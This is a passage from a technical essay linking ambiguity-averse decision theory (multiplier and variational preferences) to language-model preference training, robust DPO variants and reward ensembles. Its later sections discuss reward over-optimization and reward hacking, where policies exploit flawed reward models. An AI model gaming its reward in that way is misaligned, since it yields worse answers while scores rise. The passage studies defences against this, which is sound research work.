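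V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) }

The adversary chooses the distribution that minimizes the expected value plus a penalty, so it picks a penalized distribution only if that lowers the expected value by more than the penalty adds. At least one distribution must have zero penalty. Raising the penalties on the others limits how far the adversary can lower the total, which makes the model less cautious.

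Suppose the penalty is zero for every distribution in a set C and infinite for every other. The adversary then chooses only from C, so V(f) is the lowest expected utility over C, which is maxmin. If C contains only a single distribution q, the adversary must choose q, and the rule is ordinary expected utility. Between these extremes, the penalty can rise gradually as distributions become less plausible.

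Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, lists the axioms behind variational preferences. They include Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion, so variational preferences cannot describe somebody who seeks ambiguity. A weaker requirement replaces certainty independence. If somebody prefers a mixture of act f with a constant act to the same mixture of act g with that constant act, they must keep the preference when a different constant act is used in the same proportion. Changing the proportion may reverse it. A variational agent can therefore be cautious when the stakes are high and close to neutral when they are low, which maxmin does not allow.

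The best-known cost function comes from Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, two macroeconomists who wanted policies that would still work if their models of the economy were somewhat wrong. Their multiplier preferences, introduced in 2001, start from a best guess q, called the reference belief, and charge θ times the KL divergence from it:

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + θ × KL(p ‖ q) }

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_s log(p_s/q_s), summed over the states s. Strzalecki describes θ as the degree of trust in q. If θ is infinite, the decision-maker trusts q completely and maximises expected utility.

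Hansen and Sargent also proposed a fixed budget, under which the adversary may choose any distribution within a given KL divergence of q without penalty. This is maxmin over the set of distributions within the budget. In the running example, where q is an 80% chance of a benign request, a budget of 0.223 allows any chance from 50% to 100%. The worst-case values are then 2, 3 and 1, so the language model gives the partial answer.

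### The closed form

With a KL cost, the adversary's problem has an exact solution. Write u_s for the utility of the act in state s, and define a new distribution

p*_s = q_s exp(−u_s/θ) / Z, where Z = Σ q_s exp(−u_s/θ)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives u_s = −θ log Z − θ log(p*_s/q_s). Substituting this for the utility in the adversary's total turns it into

E_p[u] + θ KL(p ‖ q) = −θ log Z + θ KL(p ‖ p*)

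The first term on the right does not depend on p. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals p*. The adversary therefore picks p*, and the lowest total is

V(f) = −θ log E_q[exp(−u(f)/θ)]

Hahami and colleagues use this expression in place of an uncertain reward. The adversary's choice p* also resembles the policy produced by preference training, which multiplies the reference policy by exp(r/β). The sign is opposite because training moves probability towards answers with high rewards, while the adversary moves it towards states with low utility. β and θ are otherwise unrelated, since β sets the penalty for changing how the language model answers and θ sets the penalty for doubting what the user wants.

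For the full answer at θ = 20, the expectation is 0.8 × exp(−10/20) + 0.2 × exp(6/20) = 0.755, so the value is −20 × log 0.755, or about 5.6. The same calculation gives the other values.

| θ | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 1 | Full answer |
| 2 | −2.8 | 2.9 | 1 | Partial answer |
| 0.5 | −5.2 | 0.8 | 1 | Refusal |

The language model answers in full when θ is above about 11.3, gives the partial answer when θ is between about 0.62 and 11.3, and refuses when θ is lower. As θ approaches zero, the values of the full answer, partial answer and refusal approach −6, 0 and 1, which are their maxmin values when the probability of harm can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The adversary can always make the request certain to be harmful by accepting a penalty of θ × log(1/0.2), or 1.61θ. It does almost exactly that when θ is small, so the full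 answer at θ = 0.5 is worth about −6 + 0.8, or −5.2.

The adversary chooses a different distribution for each response, so the three values don't come from a single pessimistic belief. At θ = 2, it cuts the chance that the request is benign from 80% to 0.1% for the full answer and to 17% for the partial answer. It leaves the chance at 80% for the refusal, because a refusal has the same value whether or not the request is benign.

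Unlike maxmin with a fixed range, the rule always uses the best estimate, though it requires a great deal of evidence when θ is small. Under neutrality, the full answer overtakes the partial one when the chance that the request is benign reaches 60%. This threshold rises to 72% at θ = 20 and 99.8% at θ = 2.

θ has the same units as utility. Dividing every utility by ten has the same effect on the choice as multiplying θ by ten. Suppose that at θ = 2 the user receives the chosen response only one time in ten, and a refusal otherwise. The full answer is then worth 1.46 and the partial answer 1.36, so the language model now prefers the full answer. The same dependence on scale means that a value of θ tuned for one reward model can produce quite different behaviour with another whose scores are more spread out.

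### What Strzalecki's axioms add

Maccheroni and colleagues showed that multiplier preferences are one of many kinds of variational preference. Strzalecki showed that a variational agent has multiplier preferences exactly when its choices also satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle, under which outcomes that two options share do not affect the choice between them. The KL divergence penalty follows from combining this principle with the other axioms, although the principle itself does not involve KL divergence.

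One direction follows from the closed form. Ranking acts by V is the same as ranking them by Σ q_s exp(−u_s/θ), with lower totals better. If two acts have the same outcome in some state, that state adds the same amount to both totals, so it doesn't affect how the two acts rank.

Multiplier preferences can explain a two-urn version of Ellsberg's problem, even though the typical choices in Ellsberg's problem break the sure-thing principle. One urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has 100 in an unknown proportion. A bet on red from the known urn is a lottery with known odds, worth 0.5 if a win is worth 1. If the reference belief for the unknown urn is also half and half, a bet on red from it is worth only 0.38 at θ = 1.

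Multiplier preferences can explain the usual choices from the three-colour urn if the states are the possible contents of the urn. Each bet is then a lottery with known odds in every state, and the calculation is the same as in the smooth model with an exponential φ. If the states are instead the colours of the ball, the sure-thing principle applies directly to the four bets and rules those choices out.

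The axioms also make θ measurable from choices. Kocher and colleagues found a median valuation of 48% for the unknown bag, which corresponds to a θ of about 6 if a win is worth 1 and the reference belief is 50%. A θ of 6 would represent a different degree of caution on another utility scale.

### Which doubts go into the formula

The closed form gives the same ranking as the smooth model with an exponential φ when the candidate models are the two readings of the request. One candidate says that the request is certainly benign and has a weight of 0.8. The other says that it is certainly harmful and has a weight of 0.2. The full answer's expected utility is 10 under the first and −6 under the second, so with φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ) the smooth score is

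−[0.8 × exp(−10/θ) + 0.2 × exp(6/θ)]

Applying the inverse of φ, −θ log(−y), to the score y gives the closed form. The inverse preserves the order of the scores, so the two rules always make the same choice.

The earlier smooth calculation instead used 50% and 90% as the candidate chances of a benign request, and at θ = 2 it valued the full answer at 4.5, where the closed form gives −2.8. Both calculations include an adversary. In the smooth calculation, it incurs a penalty for shifting weight between the two candidates, and for the full answer it raises the weight on 50% from 25% to 89%. This lowers the overall chance of a benign request to 54%, and no shift could lower it below 50%. When the candidates are the two readings, the adversary can shift the chance of a benign request itself almost to zero. Hansen and Miao (2018) also note, in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification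 in dynamic stochastic environments*, that aversion to uncertainty about the prior, meaning the weights on the candidates, can sometimes motivate a smooth model.

The smooth model and the closed form differ most when the evidence is good. Suppose the 80% is a well-established frequency. A smooth model whose candidates are possible percentages now has only one candidate, and it gives the full answer a value of 6.8 whatever φ is. The closed form still gives −2.8 at θ = 2, which is a penalty for risk, since the odds are known. Epstein made a similar complaint about the smooth model, arguing that somebody who learned that their weights were objectively correct would still act as if the odds were unknown. Klibanoff and colleagues answered that such news should leave a single candidate. A developer who applies the closed form to the readings of a request cannot reduce them to one in this way, and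 has to raise θ as the estimate becomes more trustworthy. θ then reflects both the quality of the evidence and the attitude to ambiguity, and maxmin's set was hard to interpret for the same reason.

A decision rule can combine a set of candidate distributions with doubt about all of them. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* proposes a variational rule in which the adversary can use any distribution in a set without penalty but incurs a penalty for going outside it. If the set is a 50% to 90% chance of a benign request and the penalty is θ times the KL divergence from the nearest member, with θ = 20, the full answer is worth 0.4, the partial answer 2.8 and the refusal 1. The language model therefore gives the partial answer, although with the 80% estimate alone the same θ led it to answer in full. The developer has to justify both the set and the penalty.

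### The models compared

None of these rules describes human choices perfectly. *Ambiguity Models and the Machina Paradoxes* (Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido, 2011) shows that two examples by the economist Mark Machina falsify maxmin, α-maxmin, variational preferences and the smooth model. This matters more to economists who want to predict behaviour than to developers, who need a rule with clear and acceptable consequences.

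| Model | Score of an option | What sets the caution | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Average utility under one distribution | Nothing | Ignores how good the evidence is |
| Maxmin | Lowest expected utility over a set | The size of the set | Ignores everything but the worst case; mixes information with attitude; cannot seek ambiguity |
| α-maxmin | Weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utility over a set | The set and α | Ignores everything between the extremes; ordinary choices may not separate the set from α |
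| Smooth ambiguity | Weighted average of φ(expected utility) over candidate models | The curvature of φ, once the candidates and weights are fixed | Needs a weight for every candidate; the same φ gives different caution with a different list of candidates |
| Variational | Lowest total of expected utility and the adversary's cost | The cost function | Needs a cost for every distribution; cannot seek ambiguity |
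| Multiplier | −θ log E[exp(−u/θ)] under a reference belief | θ | θ depends on the scale of utility; penalises known risks too unless θ rises with the quality of the evidence |

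## What training objective does an ambiguity-averse attitude give?

A decision rule ranks options, but training needs an objective, a single number that rises as the policy improves. The usual objective, E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), already builds in some caution, because its KL penalty is mathematically equivalent to an adversary that tampers with the rewards. This adversary doesn't depend on the quality of the preference data, so developers who want caution where the data are poor have to add a second adversary.

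### The adversary inside the KL penalty

The Donsker-Varadhan formula, a standard result in probability theory, expresses a KL divergence as the result of a maximisation. Applied to the penalty, it gives

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = min over Δ of { E_π[r − Δ] + β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] }

Here E_π averages over answers from the trained policy and E_ref over answers from the reference policy. An imaginary adversary lowers the reward of each answer y by an amount Δ(y), which may be negative. The last term penalizes the adversary for these changes. Because it is an average under the reference policy, it penalizes large cuts more heavily for answers that the reference policy often gives.

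In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) show that the penalty on the adversary's changes works like a limit. The adversary may make any changes that keep E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] at or below 1. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) Each cut to a reward raises this average, so the adversary has to raise the rewards of other answers to compensate. Its best choice is Δ(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which lowers the reward of answers that training has made more common and raises the reward of the rest.

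In the running example, the reference policy gives each response a one-third chance and β is 1.

| Response | Reward | Probability after training | Adversary's change | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 6.8 | 88% | −0.97 | 5.83 |
| Partial answer | 4.8 | 12% | +1.03 | 5.83 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0.3% | +4.83 | 5.83 |

After the adversary's move, all three responses are worth the same, so shifting probability between them would not raise the policy's score. A policy that always answered in full would score only 5.70. The small probability that ordinary training leaves on the other responses therefore hedges against the adversary.

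The trained policy's average reward is at least 5.83 under any reward function within the adversary's limit. But that limit allows only small errors in the full answer's reward. The adversary can lower an answer's reward by at most β log(1/π_ref(y)), however much it raises the others. For the full answer, that is 1.1 points. If the request turns out to be harmful, the full answer's reward drops by 12.8 points, and the policy's average reward is about −5.3. Raising β to 20 would cover much larger errors, but the guaranteed average would fall to 4.3, and the model would refuse 28% of the time.

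The limit depends only on how often the reference policy gives an answer, and it is largest for rare answers, so the penalty is better suited to preventing over-optimization. An answer that the reference policy gives one time in a million can lose up to 13.8β points, so the policy has little reason to rely on it unless its reward is very high.

Even there, the protection depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. For an error Δ outside the limit, the formula still guarantees that the policy's true value falls short of the objective by at most β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)]. This bound is finite for large enough β if large errors are exponentially rare under the reference policy (a light-tailed distribution), but infinite for every β if the errors are heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, a policy can put slightly more probability on answers with enormous mistaken scores, which raises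 the average score a great deal and barely changes the KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) prove that with heavy-tailed errors some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

A high β protects against a bad reward model by keeping the policy near the reference policy, so the protection is only as good as the reference. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) treats the policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference as a robustness set, and derives that a wider set corresponds to a smaller β. It concludes that a noisier reference calls for a smaller β. This seems to contradict Brekelmans and colleagues, but the two results concern different dangers. In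 Wu and colleagues' set, the developer picks the policy, so a wider set gives training more freedom to move away from a bad reference.

### Putting doubt about the reward into the objective

To make caution depend on the evidence, Hahami and colleagues replace an answer's single reward with a distribution of possible rewards, p(r | x, y). One way to get this distribution is to use an ensemble of separately trained reward models. The running example can be read as an ensemble of ten reward models. Eight treat the question about cleaning products as benign and score the full answer at 10, while two treat it as harmful and score the answer at −6.

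The adversary from multiplier preferences can then replace p with a more pessimistic distribution Q, at a price set by θ. For the full answer at θ = 20, it raises the weight of the two dissenting models from 20% to 36%. The lowest total it can reach is the familiar closed form:

effective reward = −θ log E_p[exp(−r/θ)]

The developer calculates this number for each answer and uses it in place of r in the ordinary objective, and the rest of training can stay the same.

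Hahami and colleagues show that three rules already in use for ensembles are special cases or approximations of this formula. They expand it as

effective reward = μ − σ²/(2θ) + κ₃/(6θ²) − …

where μ is the mean of p, σ² is its variance, and κ₃ is its third central moment, which is negative when the distribution has a long lower tail. If θ is very large, only the mean survives, and training uses the ensemble's average score. As θ approaches zero, the adversary moves all the weight to the lowest score, and training uses the ensemble's minimum. If p is Gaussian, all the terms after the second are exactly zero, which leaves the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Developers who use the variance penalty usually tune its strength by trial and error, but the formula ties it to θ.

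### When the variance penalty goes wrong

The scores in the running example take only two values, so they are far from Gaussian. The full answer has a mean score of 6.8 and a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 × 16² = 40.96. At θ = 0.5, the variance penalty gives it an effective reward of 6.8 − 40.96, or about −34, although the exact effective reward is −5.2 and no reward model in the ensemble scores the answer below −6.

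| θ | Full answer, exact | Full answer, variance penalty | Choice, exact | Choice, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.6 | 5.8 | Full answer | Full answer |
| 10 | 4.2 | 4.8 | Partial answer | Full answer |
| 2 | −2.8 | −3.4 | Partial answer | Partial answer |
| 0.7 | −4.9 | −22.5 | Partial answer | Refusal |
| 0.5 | −5.2 | −34.2 | Refusal | Refusal |

Hahami and colleagues point out that the Gaussian rule can fall below the ensemble's minimum when θ is small, which no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify. The rule therefore exaggerates the danger when the developer wants a lot of caution. The table shows that it also understates the danger when the developer wants only a little caution. At θ = 10, the variance penalty is too mild because variance treats upward and downward deviations alike, and the risk here is a rare, severe loss.

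They nevertheless recommend the Gaussian rule as the default, because ensembles typically have only three to ten members, too few to estimate the higher terms well. With five members, even the estimate of the variance has a relative error of about 71%, and estimates of the higher terms are worse. If the exact formula is applied directly to the ensemble's scores, one very low score can dominate the result when θ is small, and a small ensemble overestimates the effective reward on average. Suppose each reward model has an independent one-in-five chance of classifying the request as harmful. In about a third of five-member ensembles, no model will do so, and for those ensembles every one of these rules will value the full answer at 10.

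The Gaussian default is reasonable if reward models disagree because of many small errors. It fits poorly when a request has two plausible readings, or when some people like an answer and others strongly dislike it, and much preference ambiguity is of these kinds. Checking whether the penalised reward has fallen below the lowest score in the ensemble would at least identify the worst cases.

All of these rules also require the spread of scores to reflect real uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues note that training on hard labels works against this, because preferences of 51% and 99% are both recorded as a win. They suggest keeping raters' degrees of confidence and training the reward model to predict them accurately.

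### The optimistic mirror image

The same distribution can produce the opposite attitude. Researchers sometimes describe preference training as a problem of inference. They imagine a yes-or-no event, "this answer is optimal", and give it a probability of exp(r/β), after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. If r is uncertain, the probability of the event is the average of exp(r/β) over p. Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, then gives

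π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · E_p[exp(r/β)]

Hahami and colleagues compare this with the ordinary solution, π_ref · exp(r/β), and find that an uncertain answer is treated as if its reward were β log E_p[exp(r/β)]. This value is never below the mean reward. For a Gaussian reward it is the mean plus σ²/(2β), so uncertainty makes an answer more attractive.

If θ and β are equal, the optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules correspond to the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. With β = 2, the training formula multiplies the full answer's reference probability by exp(5), or 148, if the request is benign, and by exp(−3), or 0.05, if it is harmful. Averaging these two factors with weights of 80 to 20 gives 119 under the optimistic rule, 30 under the neutral rule and 0.25 under the pessimistic rule. The pessimistic rule therefore makes the full answer rarer relative to a response with a reward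 of zero.

Hahami and colleagues call the optimistic formula the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model under this way of assigning probabilities, when robustness is no concern. But a developer who wants the highest expected reward, and who trusts p, should use the mean reward, because the training objective is linear in r. The optimistic formula arises only when the developer treats exp(r/β) as a probability and averages it instead of the reward. Optimism can be useful while a developer is still collecting ratings, since it leads the model to try answers whose quality is in doubt. In a finished model, it would favour answers whose high scores might be mistakes.

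### Should one setting control both penalties?

Hahami and colleagues set θ equal to β for simplicity, and say that the two need not be equal. Setting them equal removes a setting and also solves a problem of units. If a new reward model's scores are ten times as spread out, a developer who multiplies β by ten gets the same policy as before, with the same degree of pessimism.

But β and θ act in opposite directions. A larger β strengthens the pull towards the reference policy, while a larger θ weakens the adversary. A developer who distrusts the reward model and raises β to stay on familiar ground therefore also reduces the penalty for disagreement within the ensemble. That penalty takes 11.2 points off the full answer when both settings are 1, but only 1.2 points when both are 20.

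| β | θ | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite (neutral) | 88% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2% | 64% | 35% |
| 20 | Infinite (neutral) | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| 20 | 20 | 36% | 35% | 29% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 27% | 36% | 37% |

At β = 20, tied pessimism changes almost nothing. This is defensible when the uncertainty comes from unfamiliar answers, because a policy that stays near the reference will mostly write answers on which the reward model is accurate, which makes pessimism less necessary. But in the running example, the uncertainty is about what the user wants. The reference policy itself gives the full answer a third of the time, and staying close to it does not reduce that uncertainty.

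Hahami and colleagues also mention the more general choice θ = cβ, where c sets the degree of pessimism. This keeps the advantage with units. But if c is fixed, raising β still weakens the pessimism, so a developer who wants both a strong pull and strong pessimism has to lower c when raising β.

### One adversary per answer, or one for all of them

The effective reward also assumes that the adversary chooses a separate Q for every answer. The adversary can therefore treat the request as harmful when scoring the full answer and as benign when scoring a reply meant for a harmful request, even though the request is not both in any single state of the world.

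The assumption removes the value of hedging. The reply that tries to dissuade the person from hurting anyone is worth 0 if the request is benign and 6 if it is harmful. At θ = 0.5, its effective reward is 0.1, compared with 0.8 for the partial answer and 1 for the refusal. Before the KL penalty, a policy's score is the average of its answers' effective rewards. A coin toss between the partial answer and the dissuading reply therefore scores less than 0.5, and refusing looks best.

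Suppose instead that the adversary must choose one distribution over the two readings and apply it to the whole policy. The score becomes

−θ log E_k[exp(−E_π[r_k]/θ)]

where k stands for a reading of the request, or more generally for a complete reward function, and the policy's expected reward is worked out under each k before the adversary acts. The coin toss earns 3 under either reading, so its score is 3 and it beats the refusal easily. This is the benefit of mixing that Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion describes.

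Real ensembles allow similar hedging across prompts. If reward models disagree about whether people like long answers, a policy that writes some long and some short ones does tolerably under all of them. Separate adversaries would score each long answer as if people disliked length and each short one as if people liked it. Even unrelated errors partly cancel. If ten equally likely answers have independent Gaussian errors of the same size, the joint adversary's penalty is a tenth of the penalty from separate adversaries.

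*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvPO, a method that uses a joint adversary. A reward model typically converts a prompt x and answer y into a list of numbers, the embedding e(x, y), and multiplies it by a list of weights φ to get the score. AdvPO keeps the embeddings fixed and lets the adversary choose any weights within a distance b of the estimated ones. It measures distance with a matrix M built from the embeddings in the preference data, so the weights can move far only in directions that the data rarely cover. The permitted weights form an ambiguity set, to which AdvPO applies the maxmin rule.

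With ‖e‖ = √(eᵀM⁻¹e) as the measure of how unfamiliar an embedding is, the two kinds of adversary impose these penalties:

- separate adversaries: b · E_π[‖e(x, y)‖]
- one joint adversary: b · ‖E_π[e(x, y)]‖

The length of an average is never more than the average of the lengths, so the joint penalty is never larger than the average of the individual penalties. If two equally common answers have opposite embeddings, each is uncertain on its own, but the joint penalty is zero because any change in the weights that hurts one answer helps the other equally. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that their objective treats uncertainty less conservatively than penalties on individual answers do.

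They add one more element to limit pessimism. The objective subtracts the reward of a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people, and the adversary's weights apply to both sides. The penalty becomes b · ‖E_π[e(x, y)] − E[e(x, y_ref)]‖, which vanishes when the policy's answers resemble the reference responses on average. Subtracting also cancels any arbitrary constant in the reward. (Regret also compares a policy with a benchmark, but the benchmark is the best option under each reward function.)

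A joint adversary protects only against errors covered by its set of possible reward functions. AdvPO varies only the last layer of one reward model, so it doesn't protect against mistakes in the embeddings. The theory behind the distance b assumes an infinitely wide network, and in practice Zhang and colleagues tune b.

### Doubt about the preference labels

DPO trains directly on preference labels, with no separate reward model for an adversary to attack. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) propose DPO-PRO, which applies the maxmin rule to those labels alone, since the team sees human preference as the uncertainty that more data won't remove. They use it for a model that turns a health programme's priorities into a reward function. The labels in this task are uncertain because an instruction such as "prioritize older individuals"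 is open to several interpretations, and raters have to guess what policy each candidate function would lead to.

Suppose that a share q of the votes on a pair favoured answer y₁ over y₂. With such soft labels, DPO minimises

q · ℓ₁ + (1 − q) · ℓ₂, where ℓ₁ = −log σ(d) and ℓ₂ = −log σ(−d)

and d is the reward gap that the policy implies:

d = β log[π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)]

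For a single pair, the loss is lowest when σ(d) = q, so that the policy's implied preference matches the votes.

The adversary may replace q with any probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q)

This is a limit on the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, and ρ sets its size. It allows p to be anywhere within s = √(ρ q(1 − q)) of q, as long as it stays between 0 and 1. The loss is a straight line in p with slope ℓ₁ − ℓ₂, which works out at exactly −d. The adversary therefore always goes to one end of the range. If the policy favours y₁, it picks q − s, and if the policy favours y₂, it picks q + s. Substituting that choice gives, as long as p does not run into 0 or 1,

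robust loss = DPO loss + s · |d|

DPO-PRO is thus ordinary DPO with a penalty for strong preferences, and the penalty is largest when the votes are evenly split. Computing the penalty exactly takes almost no extra compute. The table shows the gap d that minimises each loss for a single pair when ρ is 0.1.

| Votes for y₁ | Adversary's range | Gap under DPO | Gap under DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% to 75% | 0.41 | 0 |
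| 80% | 67% to 93% | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 88% to 100% | 2.94 | 2.00 |
| 100% | 100% only | No limit | No limit |

When the range includes 50%, the best gap is zero and the pair has no influence. At ρ = 0.1, this happens to every pair with a vote between 35% and 65%.

The bottom row shows a weakness: a pair with a single vote has a q of 0 or 1, so s is zero and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO where there is the least evidence. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with a slightly lower number if a developer wants caution there too. More generally, the range depends on how divided the votes are, not on how many there are. The standard error of a share estimated from n votes is √(q(1 − q)/n), so ρ = 0.1 always allows for one standard error in a sample of ten, even if ten thousand people voted. Making ρ inversely proportional to the number of votes would bring the method closer to the economists'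 idea of ambiguity, which shrinks as evidence accumulates.

Caution also works differently in DPO-PRO. In the running example, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the full answer beats the partial one 98% of the time if the request is benign and almost never if it is harmful, or 79% overall. DPO would give the full answer an advantage of 1.30 points, and DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 reduces this to 0.65. The advantage disappears once ρ reaches about 0.49, but no value of ρ can make the partial answer the preferred one, because the adversary can only shrink the gap to zero. When the labels are too uncertain, the model therefore falls back on the reference policy, which is safe only if that policy already behaves well. The effective reward can reverse the ranking because it accounts for the size of the loss, which votes do not record: the full answer might lose 6 points.

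### Doubt about the whole dataset

Other robust versions of DPO let the adversary change the mix of prompts and answers as well as the labels. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods meant to keep a model working when its users differ from the raters by region, background or over time. In KLDPO, the adversary reweights the recorded comparisons within a KL limit, and each comparison's weight is proportional to exp(loss/τ), where τ sets the strength of the reweighting. WDPO lets the adversary alter the data points themselves, and approximates the result with a penalty on how sharply the loss responds to small changes in the data.

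Kim and colleagues object that such an adversary can concentrate on very unlikely prompts or answers, so that training focuses on cases that hardly matter. The objection is weaker for KLDPO as implemented, which can only reweight comparisons in the dataset, but a handful of strange ones could still dominate. The robust policies also have a weaker statistical guarantee than DPO. Under simplifying assumptions, Xu and colleagues' bound on the policies' estimation error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, while the corresponding bound for DPO shrinks with the square root. Halving the bound therefore takes sixteen times as much data for the robust policies, compared with four times as much for DPO. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis would close the gap.

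Dr. DPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, also reweights comparisons and also goes by the name of distributional robustness, yet it does the reverse. Consider two comparisons with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, which means that the policy gives the recorded preferences probabilities of 90% and 37%. With the strength setting at 1 in both methods, KLDPO puts 71% of the weight on the second comparison, and Dr. DPO puts 71% on the first. The loss that Dr. DPO minimises is

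−β′ log E[exp(−loss/β′)]

This formula gives extra weight to low values. That makes it pessimistic for rewards but optimistic here, where the values are losses and low losses come from the comparisons that the policy already fits.

Wu and colleagues designed Dr. DPO for datasets in which some labels are reversed, and ignoring comparisons that don't fit is sensible in that case. But a comparison may also fit badly because it came from someone in a minority, such as the student who needs to know about the Pell Grant. Dr. DPO then further reduces that person's influence, while KLDPO increases it, along with the influence of every mislabelled pair. A developer cannot tell from the loss alone whether a comparison is mislabelled or reflects a minority preference.

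## Does pessimistic training produce better models?

The main practical argument for pessimism is that it should prevent over-optimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers have also tested pessimistic objectives on mislabeled data and on users who differ from the raters, but those results are more mixed.

### The problem that pessimism is meant to solve

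To measure over-optimization, experimenters need to know how good each answer really is, but paying people to rate every answer written during training would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold-standard" reward model. They trained proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimized policies against the proxies, and used the gold score to track true quality.

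The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Under reinforcement learning it followed the formula

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to each setup. The gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). By the time the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large as at the peak, the formula puts the score back where it started, so a developer who trains for too long can lose everything that training gained.

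Larger policies gave better answers and gained less from the optimization, but they over-optimized by about the same amount, and their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence. A KL penalty could keep a policy closer to its starting point, but it did not measurably raise the gold score the policy reached at a given distance from that point.

DPO has the same problem, although it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO-style methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Models are known to win comparisons by giving longer answers without giving better ones, but correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

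A developer would most like to know how far a policy can move with a given preference dataset. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect, and that later work often took the reward model as given.

### Ensembles that share their mistakes

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained several reward models and optimised the policy against either their lowest score or their average score minus a penalty for variance across the models. Both rules reduced over-optimisation in a gold-model setup like Gao's.

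Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members made similar mistakes. If every reward model has learned to overvalue long answers, their scores agree, and a penalty for disagreement does not stop the policy from exploiting the error. Ensembles did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but the members still shared some errors, so disagreement within an ensemble measures only part of the ambiguity.

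Banerjee and colleagues used their ten reward models, which share one frozen network, to train GPT-2. Their variance-aware method multiplies the KL penalty on each answer by the variance of the reward models' scores for it. They trained 80 policies this way and 80 the ordinary way, and judged them with a larger reward model based on Llama 3 8B. Average reward was statistically the same, at 0.34 and 0.31. But 29% of the ordinary policies did worse than the reference model, compared with 5% of the variance-aware ones.

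The team also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral-7B on scores from larger language models. They asked the larger models for the range of ratings that a diverse population might give, and treated the midpoint of each range as the true rating. Failure rates fell in every pairing, from 36% to 7% in the best case and from 29% to 24% in the pairings that improved least. The method helped more when some answers were much more uncertain than others.

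Training had barely changed these policies, however. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the published averages, variances and failure rates imply that training raised the average reward by less than a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. The experiment is good evidence that the method makes training more predictable, but it hardly tests over-optimization.

### What the coverage theorems guarantee

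Theorists approach over-optimization through coverage, meaning how often the reference policy, which wrote the rated answers, gives the answers that another policy would give. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure it by

C(π) = E_π[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

A high C means poor coverage. If the reference policy gives the full answer about cleaning products one time in three, a policy that always answers in full has a C of 3. If the reference policy gives that answer one time in a million, C is a million. KL divergence rises only from 1.1 to 13.8 between these two cases, while the amount of data in the theorem grows in proportion to C. This is why Huang and colleagues consider the KL penalty too weak.

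χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing log z with z + log z, where z = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). The extra term adds a chi-squared penalty, which grows much faster than the KL penalty when an answer becomes far more likely than it was under the reference model. If rewards span a range R, training with the KL penalty alone can multiply an answer's probability by up to about exp(R/β), and χPO lowers that limit to about 1 + R/β. When R/β = 10, the limits are roughly 22,000 and 11.

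Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, the policy that χPO learns from n comparisons falls short of any other policy π* by at most a constant times

√(C(π*) · log|Π| / n)

where |Π| is the number of policies under consideration. The learned policy is therefore nearly as good as the best policy that the data cover well. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class, even when a good and well-covered one is available.

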